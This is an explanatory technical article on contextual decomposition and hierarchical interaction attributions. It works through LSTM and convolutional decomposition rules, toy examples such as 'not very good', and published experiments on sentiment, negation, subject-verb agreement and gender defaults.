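# Contextual decomposition and hierarchical interaction attributions for neural networks

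## Why scores for single inputs are not enough

Contextual decomposition explains individual predictions of a neural network. The user chooses a group of inputs, such as a phrase in a film review or a region of a photograph, and the method splits the network's output into a part due to that group and a part due to everything else. When *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced it, most explanation methods gave one score to each word or pixel. Such separate scores can miss how the network combines its inputs.

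### Networks, activations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned constants (biases), and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that come out of a layer for a given input are its activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

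$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the logit is 2 for "positive review" and 0 for "negative review", the positive class gets a probability of 0.88. Explanation methods often work on the logit because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. For example, raising the positive logit from 6 to 8 barely changes the probability.

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, with each word represented by a vector of learned numbers (its embedding), and carries a memory forward. In the type relevant here, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), this memory is a vector called the cell state, and gates control it. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies other activations. Gates set how much old memory stays, how much of the new word enters and how much of the result passes on. Their values depend on the current word and on the memory of earlier ones, so through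 these multiplications "not" can change the effect of "good" two words later.

A convolutional network, the standard design for image tasks in the 2010s, slides small grids of weights across the image, so the same pattern detector runs at every position. Pooling layers then shrink the result, for example by keeping only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. Early layers respond to small patches of the image and later ones to larger regions.

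Current language models are transformers, whose central part is the attention head. A head moves information between positions in a text. For each position, it computes a weight for every position it can draw on and adds up vectors from those positions, scaled by the weights. A layer has several heads side by side, usually followed by a small multi-layer perceptron. In BERT-type models a head can draw on the whole text, while in generative GPT-type models it can draw only on the text so far.

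### Three ways to score a single input

An attribution is a score for how much an input contributed to one prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions relative to a baseline, a neutral input that represents the absence of the features. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause already have in mind what would have happened without it. The baseline is often a black picture for images, and may be a vector of zeros or a mask token for text.

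The choice of baseline can matter a good deal in practice. Murdoch and colleagues had to experiment at length and get advice from the inventors of a baseline-dependent method before it gave reasonable values on their LSTMs. They settled on a sequence of full stops as the neutral baseline.

The simplest of the three methods is gradient times input. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output $f$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly, and the score is

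$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, gradient times input is the coefficient times the feature value, which is how practitioners have long inspected linear models. For a network, this score can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, all of it due to $x$, but the gradient is 0, so the score is also 0.

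Integrated gradients, the method they propose instead, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The proof requires a function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and the method works less well on some recent architectures. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a large, unstable gap between the sum of the scores and $f(x) - f(x')$ on a mixture-of-experts model, a network that routes each token to a few of its many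 sub-networks. Holding the routing fixed shrank the gap substantially.

Occlusion does without gradients. One replaces an input with its baseline value, runs the network again, and records the change:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

The score's main attraction is that it corresponds to an experiment anyone can repeat. Computing it takes one run of the network per input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that some methods of this kind can take hours for a single image.

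### The case of "not very good"

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, illustrate the trouble with the phrase "not very good". "Very" strengthens "good" into a strongly positive phrase, and "not" then turns the whole phrase negative. An invented scoring function with this behaviour lets one work through the arithmetic. Let $n$, $v$ and $g$ be 1 when "not", "very" and "good" are present and 0 when a baseline replaces them, and let the positive logit be

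$$f = g\,(2 + v)(1 - 2n)$$

while the negative logit stays at 0. Then "good" alone gets +2, "very good" +3, "not good" −2 and "not very good" −3. Any text without "good" gets 0. These are the scores of the three words in the full phrase:

| Method | "not" | "very" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −6 | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| Integrated gradients | −2.67 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −3 |
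| Occlusion | −6 | −1 | −3 | −10 |

None of the three methods gives "good" a positive score. Integrated gradients gives it a score close to neutral, because the gradient for "good" is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second. Adding up word scores does not recover the model's score for the phrase either. The sum for "very good" is −0.33 under integrated gradients and −4 under the other two methods, although the model gives the phrase +3 on its own.

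The occlusion scores in the table are calculated correctly. Deleting "good" from "not very good" raises the logit from −3 to 0, so the word's score is −3 and it does count against the positive class in this sentence. But "good" counts for the positive class when it stands alone, and one number per word cannot represent both facts. The table shows all three words pushing towards "negative", but a model that had learned to treat each word as negative on its own would also produce three negative scores.

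Multiplying out the function shows where the missing information sits:

$$f = 2g + vg - 4ng - 2nvg$$

The first term belongs to one word, and the other three are interactions. Informally, an interaction is the difference between a group's joint effect and the sum of its members' separate effects. Here "not" and "good" have separate effects of 0 and +2 and a joint effect of −2, so their interaction is −4. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) describes an interaction as one feature's effect depending on the state of another, and notes that it need not take the form of a product.

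The expansion also explains the table. Gradient times input and occlusion assign each interaction in full to every word in it, so "good" receives 2 + 1 − 4 − 2 = −3, and the total overshoots because the same term counts two or three times. Integrated gradients divides each term equally among its members in this example, so "good" receives 2 + ½ − 2 − ⅔, or −0.17. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends this analysis to fourteen methods, rewriting each as a way of dividing independent effects and interaction effects among the inputs.

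How to divide an output among inputs is partly a matter of taste. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", and they state in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions.

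### What happens in trained networks

Trained networks show the same pattern. Murdoch and colleagues looked at the phrase "used to be my favorite" in an LSTM trained on restaurant and business reviews. A linear model of the same data ranks "favorite" in the 93rd percentile of words for positive sentiment, but all four earlier methods they tried on the LSTM scored it as neutral or strongly negative. They then collected film reviews in which a stretch of between one and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. Adding up the integrated gradients word scores over each stretch gave a negative total for 87% of the positive stretches.

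That figure should be read with caution because human annotators labeled the stretches by the sentiment of each phrase, while an attribution measures how the words affected the output in context. The toy function shows that these can differ even when the method is not at fault. The comparison also comes from the inventors of a rival method. Still, it does show that such scores are a poor guide to which passages the network would classify as positive if it were given them separately, which is how users often read heat maps.

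The problem persists in larger language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", so "fails" looks like praise. Masking "never" flips the model's output from positive to negative.

In a second case, the wrong diagnosis led to a repair that did not work. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem with one clearly right answer, which the model gave only 8% of the time. SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, attributed the errors to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. An interaction method picked out both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all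 four words brought the failure rate close to zero. The paper gives no result for replacing "pulling" and "lever" alone, so the experiment shows that the single-word diagnosis was inadequate but does not quite prove that all four words had to act together.

Single-token methods sometimes highlight the right words. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a token-level method called Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase "very little positive" in a negative film review, where "positive" alone would mislead. A reader who knows English can see how the three words combine, but the scores only place them among the most important tokens.

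### Image regions and spurious features

The case for group scores is more basic with images, since a single pixel rarely means anything. Ancona and colleagues made attribution maps by sliding grey squares of different sizes over a photograph, and only the bigger squares produced a map centred on the main subject. A small square leaves enough of an object visible for the network to still recognise it, so covering the whole object has a larger effect than the effects of the small squares would suggest.

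Groups of pixels also matter for finding out when a network is right for a bad reason. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where people want to use the model. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, describe an example in a widely used collection of skin-lesion photographs. About half the images of benign lesions show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the images of cancers do. A network trained on the collection learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. This reliance does little harm to accuracy on test images from the same collection, where a network that Rieger and colleagues trained to ignore the patches did only slightly better. In a clinic, however, a patch next to a melanoma could push the prediction towards "benign". Detecting the reliance, and later training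 it away, requires a score for the patch as a whole.

### The line of work from 2018 to 2026

Most of the methods in this area come from the group of Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. W. James Murdoch began the 2018 paper on contextual decomposition as an intern at Google Brain, where his co-author Peter J. Liu worked. The paper covered only LSTMs and split each LSTM state into a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ.

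In work published in 2019, Chandan Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended the method to convolutional networks. Because an input with $n$ features has $2^n$ possible groups, far too many to show anyone, they also built a tree that starts from single words or image patches and merges them step by step into larger groups, with a score at each node. In 2020, Laura Rieger of the Technical University of Denmark joined the three of them to work on explanation penalties, which are terms in the training loss that penalize a network for relying on features a person has ruled out. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) reviews these papers, along with a variant that scores transformed inputs such as the frequencies in an image.

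Hsu, Zhou and colleagues later extended contextual decomposition to transformers by working out rules for attention, in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024, revised 2025). They also used the method for a new purpose, finding a circuit, which is a subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Earlier work started from a group of words, but they start from the activation of an internal component, such as an attention head, and trace its contribution through the rest of the network.

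Also in 2025, Yu and other Berkeley researchers used a different method, SPEX, to find interactions by masking many combinations of inputs, without using the network's internals. SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce that number in *ProxySPEX*. Researchers have also continued to use decomposition. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses the transformer version to find a circuit for a task in one language, then adapts that circuit to languages with little training data.

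## Contextual decomposition in recurrent networks

Murdoch and colleagues built contextual decomposition around the gates of the LSTM. The method splits every product that a gate forms into a part for the chosen phrase and a part for everything else. The arithmetic is simple, but the scores depend on several rules that could have been chosen differently.

### The LSTM equations and the split

At step $t$, an LSTM takes in a word vector $x_t$ and its own previous state $h_{t-1}$, and computes

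$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The $W$ and $V$ are learned weight matrices, the $b$ are biases, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The vector $g_t$ holds new content that could enter the memory $c_t$. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of this content enters, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the state $h_t$. After the last word, a final weight matrix $W$ turns $h_T$ into the logits $Wh_T$.

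The user picks a phrase, and the method writes both the state and the memory as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The β parts are meant to hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ parts everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. All four parts start at zero, and the method updates them word by word. At the end the logits are $W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, and $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. Since this score adds directly to the logit, one can read it like a coefficient in a logistic regression.

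Matrix multiplication keeps the two parts separate, because $V(\beta + \gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. The squashing functions and the products between gates mix them, so each of these operations needs its own rule.

### Writing a gate as a sum

The input gate applies a sigmoid to the sum of four terms, $W_i x_t$, $V_i\beta_{t-1}$, $V_i\gamma_{t-1}$ and $b_i$. Because the sigmoid is not additive, the method needs a way to divide the gate's value among the terms. Murdoch and colleagues add the terms one at a time, record how much each changes the sigmoid's output, and average these changes over the possible orders.

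Suppose a tanh receives two terms, 1 and −2, so that its output is tanh(−1) = −0.762. If the 1 goes in first, the output rises from 0 to 0.762, and the −2 then lowers it by 1.523. If the −2 goes in first, the output falls to −0.964, and the 1 then raises it by 0.202. Averaging the two orders gives the 1 a contribution of 0.482 and the −2 a contribution of −1.244. These add up to −0.762, as they should. For $N$ terms the rule is

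$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big)\Big]$$

where π runs over all orders and $P_\pi(k)$ is the set of terms that precede $y_k$ in that order. There are never more than four terms, so there are at most 24 orders to average.

Within a single activation function, this is exactly the formula for the Shapley value, with the terms as players and the tanh of their sum as the payoff. But the method applies the rule separately at each gate and feeds the results into the next step, so the final score is generally not the Shapley value of the phrase for the whole network. Murdoch and colleagues describe the rule only as an approximation to Shapley values.

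They also got better results by averaging only over orders in which the bias comes first. If the 1 in the example is a bias, it now gets 0.762 and the other term gets −1.523. Treating the bias separately is also practical for the sigmoid, because σ(0) is ½ rather than 0. The contributions add up to the gate's value only if one of them includes that ½, and assigning σ(b) to the bias does this.

A term's contribution under this rule depends on the terms beside it. A term of 1 receives 0.762 on its own, 0.482 next to −2, and 0.396 next to +2. If the 1 comes from the phrase and the other term from the rest of the sentence, β changes when the rest of the sentence changes. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) raise this as a mathematical objection in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, because β is supposed to represent the phrase alone, yet computing it uses γ.

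### Expanding the products

Once each gate is a sum, $i_t \odot g_t$ is a product of two sums, and multiplying it out gives a list of cross-terms. When the current word lies inside the phrase, the cross-terms go to β or γ as follows:

- A product of two factors from the phrase goes to β. Factors from the phrase are those that come from $x_t$, $\beta_{t-1}$ or $\beta^c_{t-1}$.
- A product of a factor from the phrase and a bias also goes to β.
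- Any product with a factor from $\gamma_{t-1}$ or $\gamma^c_{t-1}$ goes to γ.
- The product of the two biases, $L(b_i) \odot L(b_g)$, goes to γ.

In symbols, the phrase's part of the new content is

$$\beta^u_t = \big[L(W_i x_t) + L(V_i\beta_{t-1})\big] \odot \big[L(W_g x_t) + L(V_g\beta_{t-1}) + L(b_g)\big] + L(b_i) \odot \big[L(W_g x_t) + L(V_g\beta_{t-1})\big]$$

and $\gamma^u_t$ is whatever remains of $i_t \odot g_t$. The old memory splits in the same way:

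$$\beta^f_t = \big[L(W_f x_t) + L(V_f\beta_{t-1}) + L(b_f)\big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$

$$\gamma^f_t = L(V_f\gamma_{t-1}) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}$$

Adding the two gives the new memory, with $\beta^c_t = \beta^f_t + \beta^u_t$ and $\gamma^c_t = \gamma^f_t + \gamma^u_t$.

When the current word lies outside the phrase, every product that involves $x_t$ goes to γ. The general formula in the 2018 appendix instead adds $L(W_f x_t) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ to $\gamma^f_t$ for words inside the phrase. This looks like a misprint, because the parts would then no longer add up to $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$.

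An invented LSTM with a single memory cell shows the rules at work. It reads "not good", and the chosen phrase is "good". At the second word $\beta_{t-1}$ is zero, because the phrase has only just begun, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ carries the effect of "not". Suppose the input gate's value of 0.4 divides into 0.2 from "good", −0.3 from "not" and 0.5 from the bias, and that the new content of 0.7 divides into 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1. The nine cross-terms are:

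| Input gate | New content: "good" (0.8) | New content: "not" (−0.2) | New content: bias (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" (0.2) | 0.16 to β | −0.04 to γ | 0.02 to β |
| "not" (−0.3) | −0.24 to γ | 0.06 to γ | −0.03 to γ |
| bias (0.5) | 0.40 to β | −0.10 to γ | 0.05 to γ |

The whole product is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which the method splits into 0.58 for β and −0.30 for γ. The most negative term, −0.24, arises because "not" partly closes the gate on the content of "good". The method counts this term under γ as an interaction with a word outside the phrase.

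Suppose also that "not" had left −0.5 in the memory and that the forget gate is 0.8. That adds −0.40 to γ, so $\beta^c = 0.58$ and $\gamma^c = -0.70$. The last step is the output gate:

$$h_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t) + o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t) = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The averaging rule splits tanh(−0.12) into 0.504 for "good" and −0.623 for the rest. Multiplying by the output gate of 0.5 gives 0.252 and −0.312. The hidden state is slightly negative, at −0.060, but the score for "good" is clearly positive. None of the three single-word methods gave "good" a clearly positive score in the earlier "not very good" example.

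Contextual decomposition does not split the output gate $o_t$. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting it in the same way as the forget gate did not improve results. Words outside the phrase therefore have a second way to affect β, since $o_t$ depends on them and multiplies β directly.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, found that the final scores add up to the logits with an average relative error below $10^{-5}$. They note that this does not show whether the method divides credit correctly between the phrase and its interactions. For example, a rule that put every term into γ would pass the same check.

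### The 2018 sentiment experiments

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on two LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. One was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews of 2 to 52 words in which people labelled the sentiment of each review and every phrase in its parse tree. This LSTM reached 87.2% accuracy. The other was trained on 560,000 Yelp business reviews and had an error rate of 4.6%. To save computation, they scored only Yelp reviews of at most 40 words, although the average Yelp review had about 160 words.

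The first test checked how closely each word's score in the LSTM matched its coefficient in a logistic regression trained on the same dataset. On the film reviews, the regression ignored word order and reached 83.2% accuracy, not far behind the LSTM. The reasoning was that a sensible scoring method should roughly agree with such a model.

Another test used the long phrases already described, whose sentiment is opposed to that of the review. One review, for example, begins by saying how easy it is to love an actress, then complains about her choice of roles. Good scores should separate the positive phrases from the negative ones. Murdoch and colleagues measured this separation with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. It is 1 if the groups do not overlap and 0 if they are not separated in the expected direction.

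| Method | Word correlation, film reviews | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposed phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

Leave one out is a form of occlusion that replaces a word's vector with zeros. Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, also adds terms one at a time, but only in reading order.

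For single words, contextual decomposition scores only slightly higher than integrated gradients on the film reviews, and lower than cell decomposition on Yelp. It has a larger lead for phrases, where cell decomposition wrongly gives negative phrases higher scores than positive ones. The two tests also rank the other methods differently. Gradient times input comes last for words but second for phrases. The tests evidently measure different things, so a high score on one is weak evidence that a method is accurate in general.

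A similar comparison used Yelp phrases of up to five words that have a strong sentiment but contain a part with the opposite sentiment. The phrases were found with an n-gram regression, a linear model with coefficients for both single words and short word sequences. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Across all such phrases, the earlier methods gave positive and negative parts nearly identical scores, while contextual decomposition clearly separated them. Murdoch and colleagues show this in plots but give no statistic.

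### The negation test

The test closest to the method's purpose concerned negation. Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negation word, such as "not", "never" or "lacks", comes before a part with clear sentiment. They computed an interaction score for each:

$$\text{score(whole phrase)} - \text{score(negation)} - \text{score(negated part)}$$

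This quantity was −4 for "not good" in the toy function. In the trained LSTM, negations that turn a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", got clearly different scores from those that turn it negative, such as "isn't very interesting". Both sets of scores lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of interaction scores for all short phrases. Leave-one-out was the only other method compared that could produce such scores, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero, so it would miss many negations.

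The vector $\beta_T$ can also represent a phrase. When it is averaged over many reviews, the nearest neighbours of "not bad" include "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" include "not funny". These are a few selected examples, but they suggest that the LSTM represents negated phrases by their combined meaning.

Saphra and Lopez turned the same subtraction into a general measure for language models, which predict the next word. For two groups of words $A$ and $B$, they compute

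$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

where $h_A$ is the relevant part, β, when $A$ is the chosen group. The measure is 0 if the two contributions simply add up. They trained an LSTM on Wikipedia text and ran it on English sentences with known grammatical structure. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for instance, "trick" is one grammatical link from "questions" and four from "the". Words interacted more when they were closer in the grammar, also among pairs that were equally far apart in the sentence. That is encouraging, because the decomposition has no access to the grammar. But Saphra and Lopez warn that the measure depends on the very split between phrase and interactions that might be wrong.

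### What agreement with labels can establish

The 2018 comparisons judged the scores against human labels and the word coefficients of a linear model. None of them changed the LSTM or its input to see whether a score predicted the result. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, argue that the comparison with word coefficients is "not adequate", because a model that ignores word order cannot show what an LSTM does with it. They have a similar concern about the phrase labels, which ignore the rest of the sentence. A perfect correlation with the linear model would even be suspicious, because it would mean that the scores had missed everything the LSTM learned beyond single words.

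Jin and colleagues showed the problem by comparing contextual decomposition with a simple baseline. They gave the model the phrase alone and used its prediction as the phrase's score. On LSTMs trained on film reviews, the baseline correlated better with linear coefficients for words (0.68 against 0.62 for contextual decomposition) and with human labels for phrases (0.56 against 0.47). It also did better for words on Yelp (0.79 against 0.75). Contextual decomposition did better only on a task of identifying how two entities in a sentence are related (0.65 against 0.58).

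A score that does not depend on the surrounding sentence cannot explain what a phrase does in that sentence. If such a score does well on these tests, the tests mostly measure whether a method recovers the phrase's usual sentiment. Recovering that sentiment is useful for checking, for example, whether a network treats "my favorite" as praise, but it does not show that β correctly explains how the LSTM reached its prediction.

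Jin and colleagues, by contrast, think a phrase's score should be independent of its context. They changed the rule for activation functions so that it averages over many plausible contexts instead of using the actual γ. This raised the correlations on film reviews to 0.72 for words and 0.57 for phrases, though the phrase result is barely better than giving the LSTM the phrase alone. Context-independent scores are useful for finding out how combining two phrases changes the result, but less suited to finding out what "good" did in one particular review.

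Arras and colleagues tested word-level scores by removing words from 1,849 film reviews of at least ten words each. They removed up to three words per review, in order of their scores, and recorded how much accuracy fell for reviews the LSTM had classified correctly. They scaled the results so that removing random words gives 0 and using an occlusion method, which measures the change in probability directly, gives 100. Contextual decomposition scored 92, gradient times input 66, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, 97. They also removed the lowest-scoring words from misclassified reviews, which should raise accuracy. On this test contextual decomposition scored only 36, compared with 31 for gradient times input and 49 for relevance propagation.

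So the word scores identify words that the LSTM relies on, and they do this much better than gradients when the words support the correct class. This result does not extend to phrase or negation scores, which the method was meant to add. Arras and colleagues also found a counterexample in much simpler networks, where the method recovers the inputs of an LSTM trained to add two numbers but not those of one trained to subtract them.

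### Choosing which interactions belong to the phrase

Murdoch and colleagues put every interaction with an outside word into γ. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argue that this discards information that may be needed, for example when a verb must agree with its subject. In "The boys near the car greet", the form "greet" depends only on "boys", but the words in between act through the gates to affect when the network should use the information that the subject is plural. Under the 2018 rules, the subject loses credit each time another word acts on its content in this way.

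Their generalised contextual decomposition lets the user choose which kinds of cross-term count as inside the phrase. They first merge the current word into β or γ, so each gate has three parts: β, γ and the bias. They call the biases "intercepts", which avoids confusion with gender bias. Multiplying out the memory update gives 15 cross-terms, six from the forget gate and nine from the input gate. The 2018 rules assign five of these to β. Jumelet and colleagues use three main settings:

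- The standard setting keeps those five. It adds the terms in which the phrase supplies the content and outside words supply the gate. It also adds the product of two intercepts when the current word belongs to the phrase. Terms in which the phrase gates outside content stay in γ.
- The intercept setting puts all words into γ and starts β from the intercepts and the network's initial state. It shows what the network would favour by default, although the sentence can still gate that default.
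- The setting without intercepts keeps only the phrase's own products and the terms in which outside words gate its content.

The choice can change a score a great deal. In the "not good" example, the 2018 rules gave "good" 0.58 of the new content. The standard setting adds the −0.24 from the gating by "not" and the 0.05 from the two biases, which makes 0.39. The setting without intercepts gives 0.16 − 0.24, or −0.08, which makes the score negative. The network and the nine numbers in the table are the same in all three cases, so the contribution of a phrase depends on how the interactions are assigned.

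Jumelet and colleagues changed two other rules. They split the output gate as well, which Murdoch and colleagues had left whole, and averaged over all orders of the terms. They argue that always putting the intercept first makes its share independent of the size of the other terms and generally too large. They noticed the effect of this rule only after peer review and report results for both versions.

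### Default number and gender

They applied the method to a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. They reran the experiments on another LSTM language model and report similar results. For number agreement, they used sentences like the one about the boys and the car, where the second noun can distract the model. They then measured how often the correct verb form got a higher score than the wrong one, using either the full model or only the β part under each setting. The percentages are:

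| Subject / second noun | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular / singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular / plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural / singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural / plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

With the intercepts alone, the model almost always scores the singular verb higher, whatever the subject. Without the intercepts, a plural subject is still enough to produce the plural verb, but a singular subject is often not enough to produce the singular one. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the model's default, and that it predicts a plural verb only when the input contains evidence for one.

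They also infer that singular predictions rely on information outside the subject, because accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.0% when only the subject counts. This inference is less secure, because the output layer has its own intercepts, which favour plural verbs. Without them, the singular subject alone reaches 99.7%, slightly above the full model. The result for intercepts alone does not have this problem, since it hardly changes when the output intercepts are removed.

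The size of the effect depends partly on how the order of terms is handled. If the intercept always comes first, accuracy for singular subjects without intercepts is only about 14% to 15%, compared with 60.5% and 72.7% when averaging over all orders. Accuracy for plural subjects also falls, but only to about 82%. The pattern is the same under both rules, which supports the claim of a default. However, the experiment separated terms within ordinary runs of the model and did not remove the intercepts from the network to see which verbs it would then choose. It therefore does not establish that the link between plural subjects and verbs is "causal", as Jumelet and colleagues describe it.

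The gender experiment used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", with 500 sentences for each combination of genders. When both people were unambiguously male, the full model always gave "he" a higher probability than "she". When both were female, it did so in only 1.2% of cases. The decomposition shows that female nouns contribute more to "she" and male nouns more to "he", so the model's predictions come from the right words.

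The results differ for job titles that are male or female only by stereotype. The model preferred "he" in 100% of sentences with two stereotypically male titles, and still did in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female ones, such as nurse or housekeeper. These figures come from the model's ordinary predictions, so they do not depend on any decomposition rule.

The decomposition helps locate the male default. Part of it is in the output layer, where "he" has an intercept of 7.75 and "she" 6.09. Other things being equal, that difference makes "he" about five times as probable, which is enough to hide what the nouns contribute. In sentences with two women, the subject's contribution together with the output intercepts favours "he" 77.2% of the time, but only 0.8% of the time without those intercepts. The gates inside the LSTM also have a male default, since their intercepts alone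 favour "he" in at least 84.8% of cases in every condition.

The model's default matches the more common form in the training text for pronouns but not for verbs. "He" is nearly four times as frequent as "she", and the default is masculine. The plural verb forms in the test occur more than five times as often as the singular ones, yet the default is singular. Jumelet and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they note that finding out what determines the default would require studying a wider range of models.

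## Decomposition rules for convolutional networks and transformers

The LSTM rules are specific to gates, but the idea behind them carries over to other networks. Singh and colleagues treat a network as a chain of $L$ layers that turns an input $x$ into logits:

$$g(x) = g_L(g_{L-1}(\dots g_1(x)))$$

Each kind of layer has a decomposition rule that maps the pair $(\beta_{i-1}, \gamma_{i-1})$ to a new pair $(\beta_i, \gamma_i)$. The only requirement is that $\beta_i + \gamma_i$ equals the layer's true activation. $\beta_0$ is the input with everything outside the chosen group set to zero, and $\gamma_0$ is the rest of the input. Applying the rules in sequence splits the logits into $\beta_L + \gamma_L$, where $\beta_L$ is the group score. This takes about as much computation as running the network once.

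### Rules for convolutional networks

In a linear or convolutional layer, the weights $W$ act on β and γ separately, but the bias $b$ belongs to neither. Write $p = W\beta_{i-1}$ and $q = W\gamma_{i-1}$ for the two weighted parts. Singh and colleagues divide the bias in proportion to their sizes:

$$\beta_i = p + \frac{|p|}{|p| + |q|}\, b$$

$$\gamma_i = q + \frac{|q|}{|p| + |q|}\, b$$

The formula applies to each unit of the layer separately. Suppose that at one unit $W\beta = 3$, $W\gamma = -1$ and $b = 2$. The chosen group gets three quarters of the bias, so the new $\beta$ is $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$ and the new $\gamma$ is $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. These add up to the true activation of 4. Because the shares depend on absolute values, a large bias can reverse the sign of a part. With a bias of 8, the two parts become 9 and 1, so the irrelevant part is positive even though it contributed $-1$ before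 the bias was added.

For max-pooling, the rule takes β and γ from the position that the full network selects. Suppose one position has β = 5 and γ = −4, and its neighbour has β = 1 and γ = 2. The totals are 1 and 3, so pooling selects the neighbour, and the group's contribution after pooling is 1, even though its largest contribution was at the first position.

Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, only multiplies activations by constants. The rule multiplies β and γ by the same constants.

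For the ReLU, the group gets what the function would return for β alone, and γ gets the difference from the true output:

$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

$$\gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

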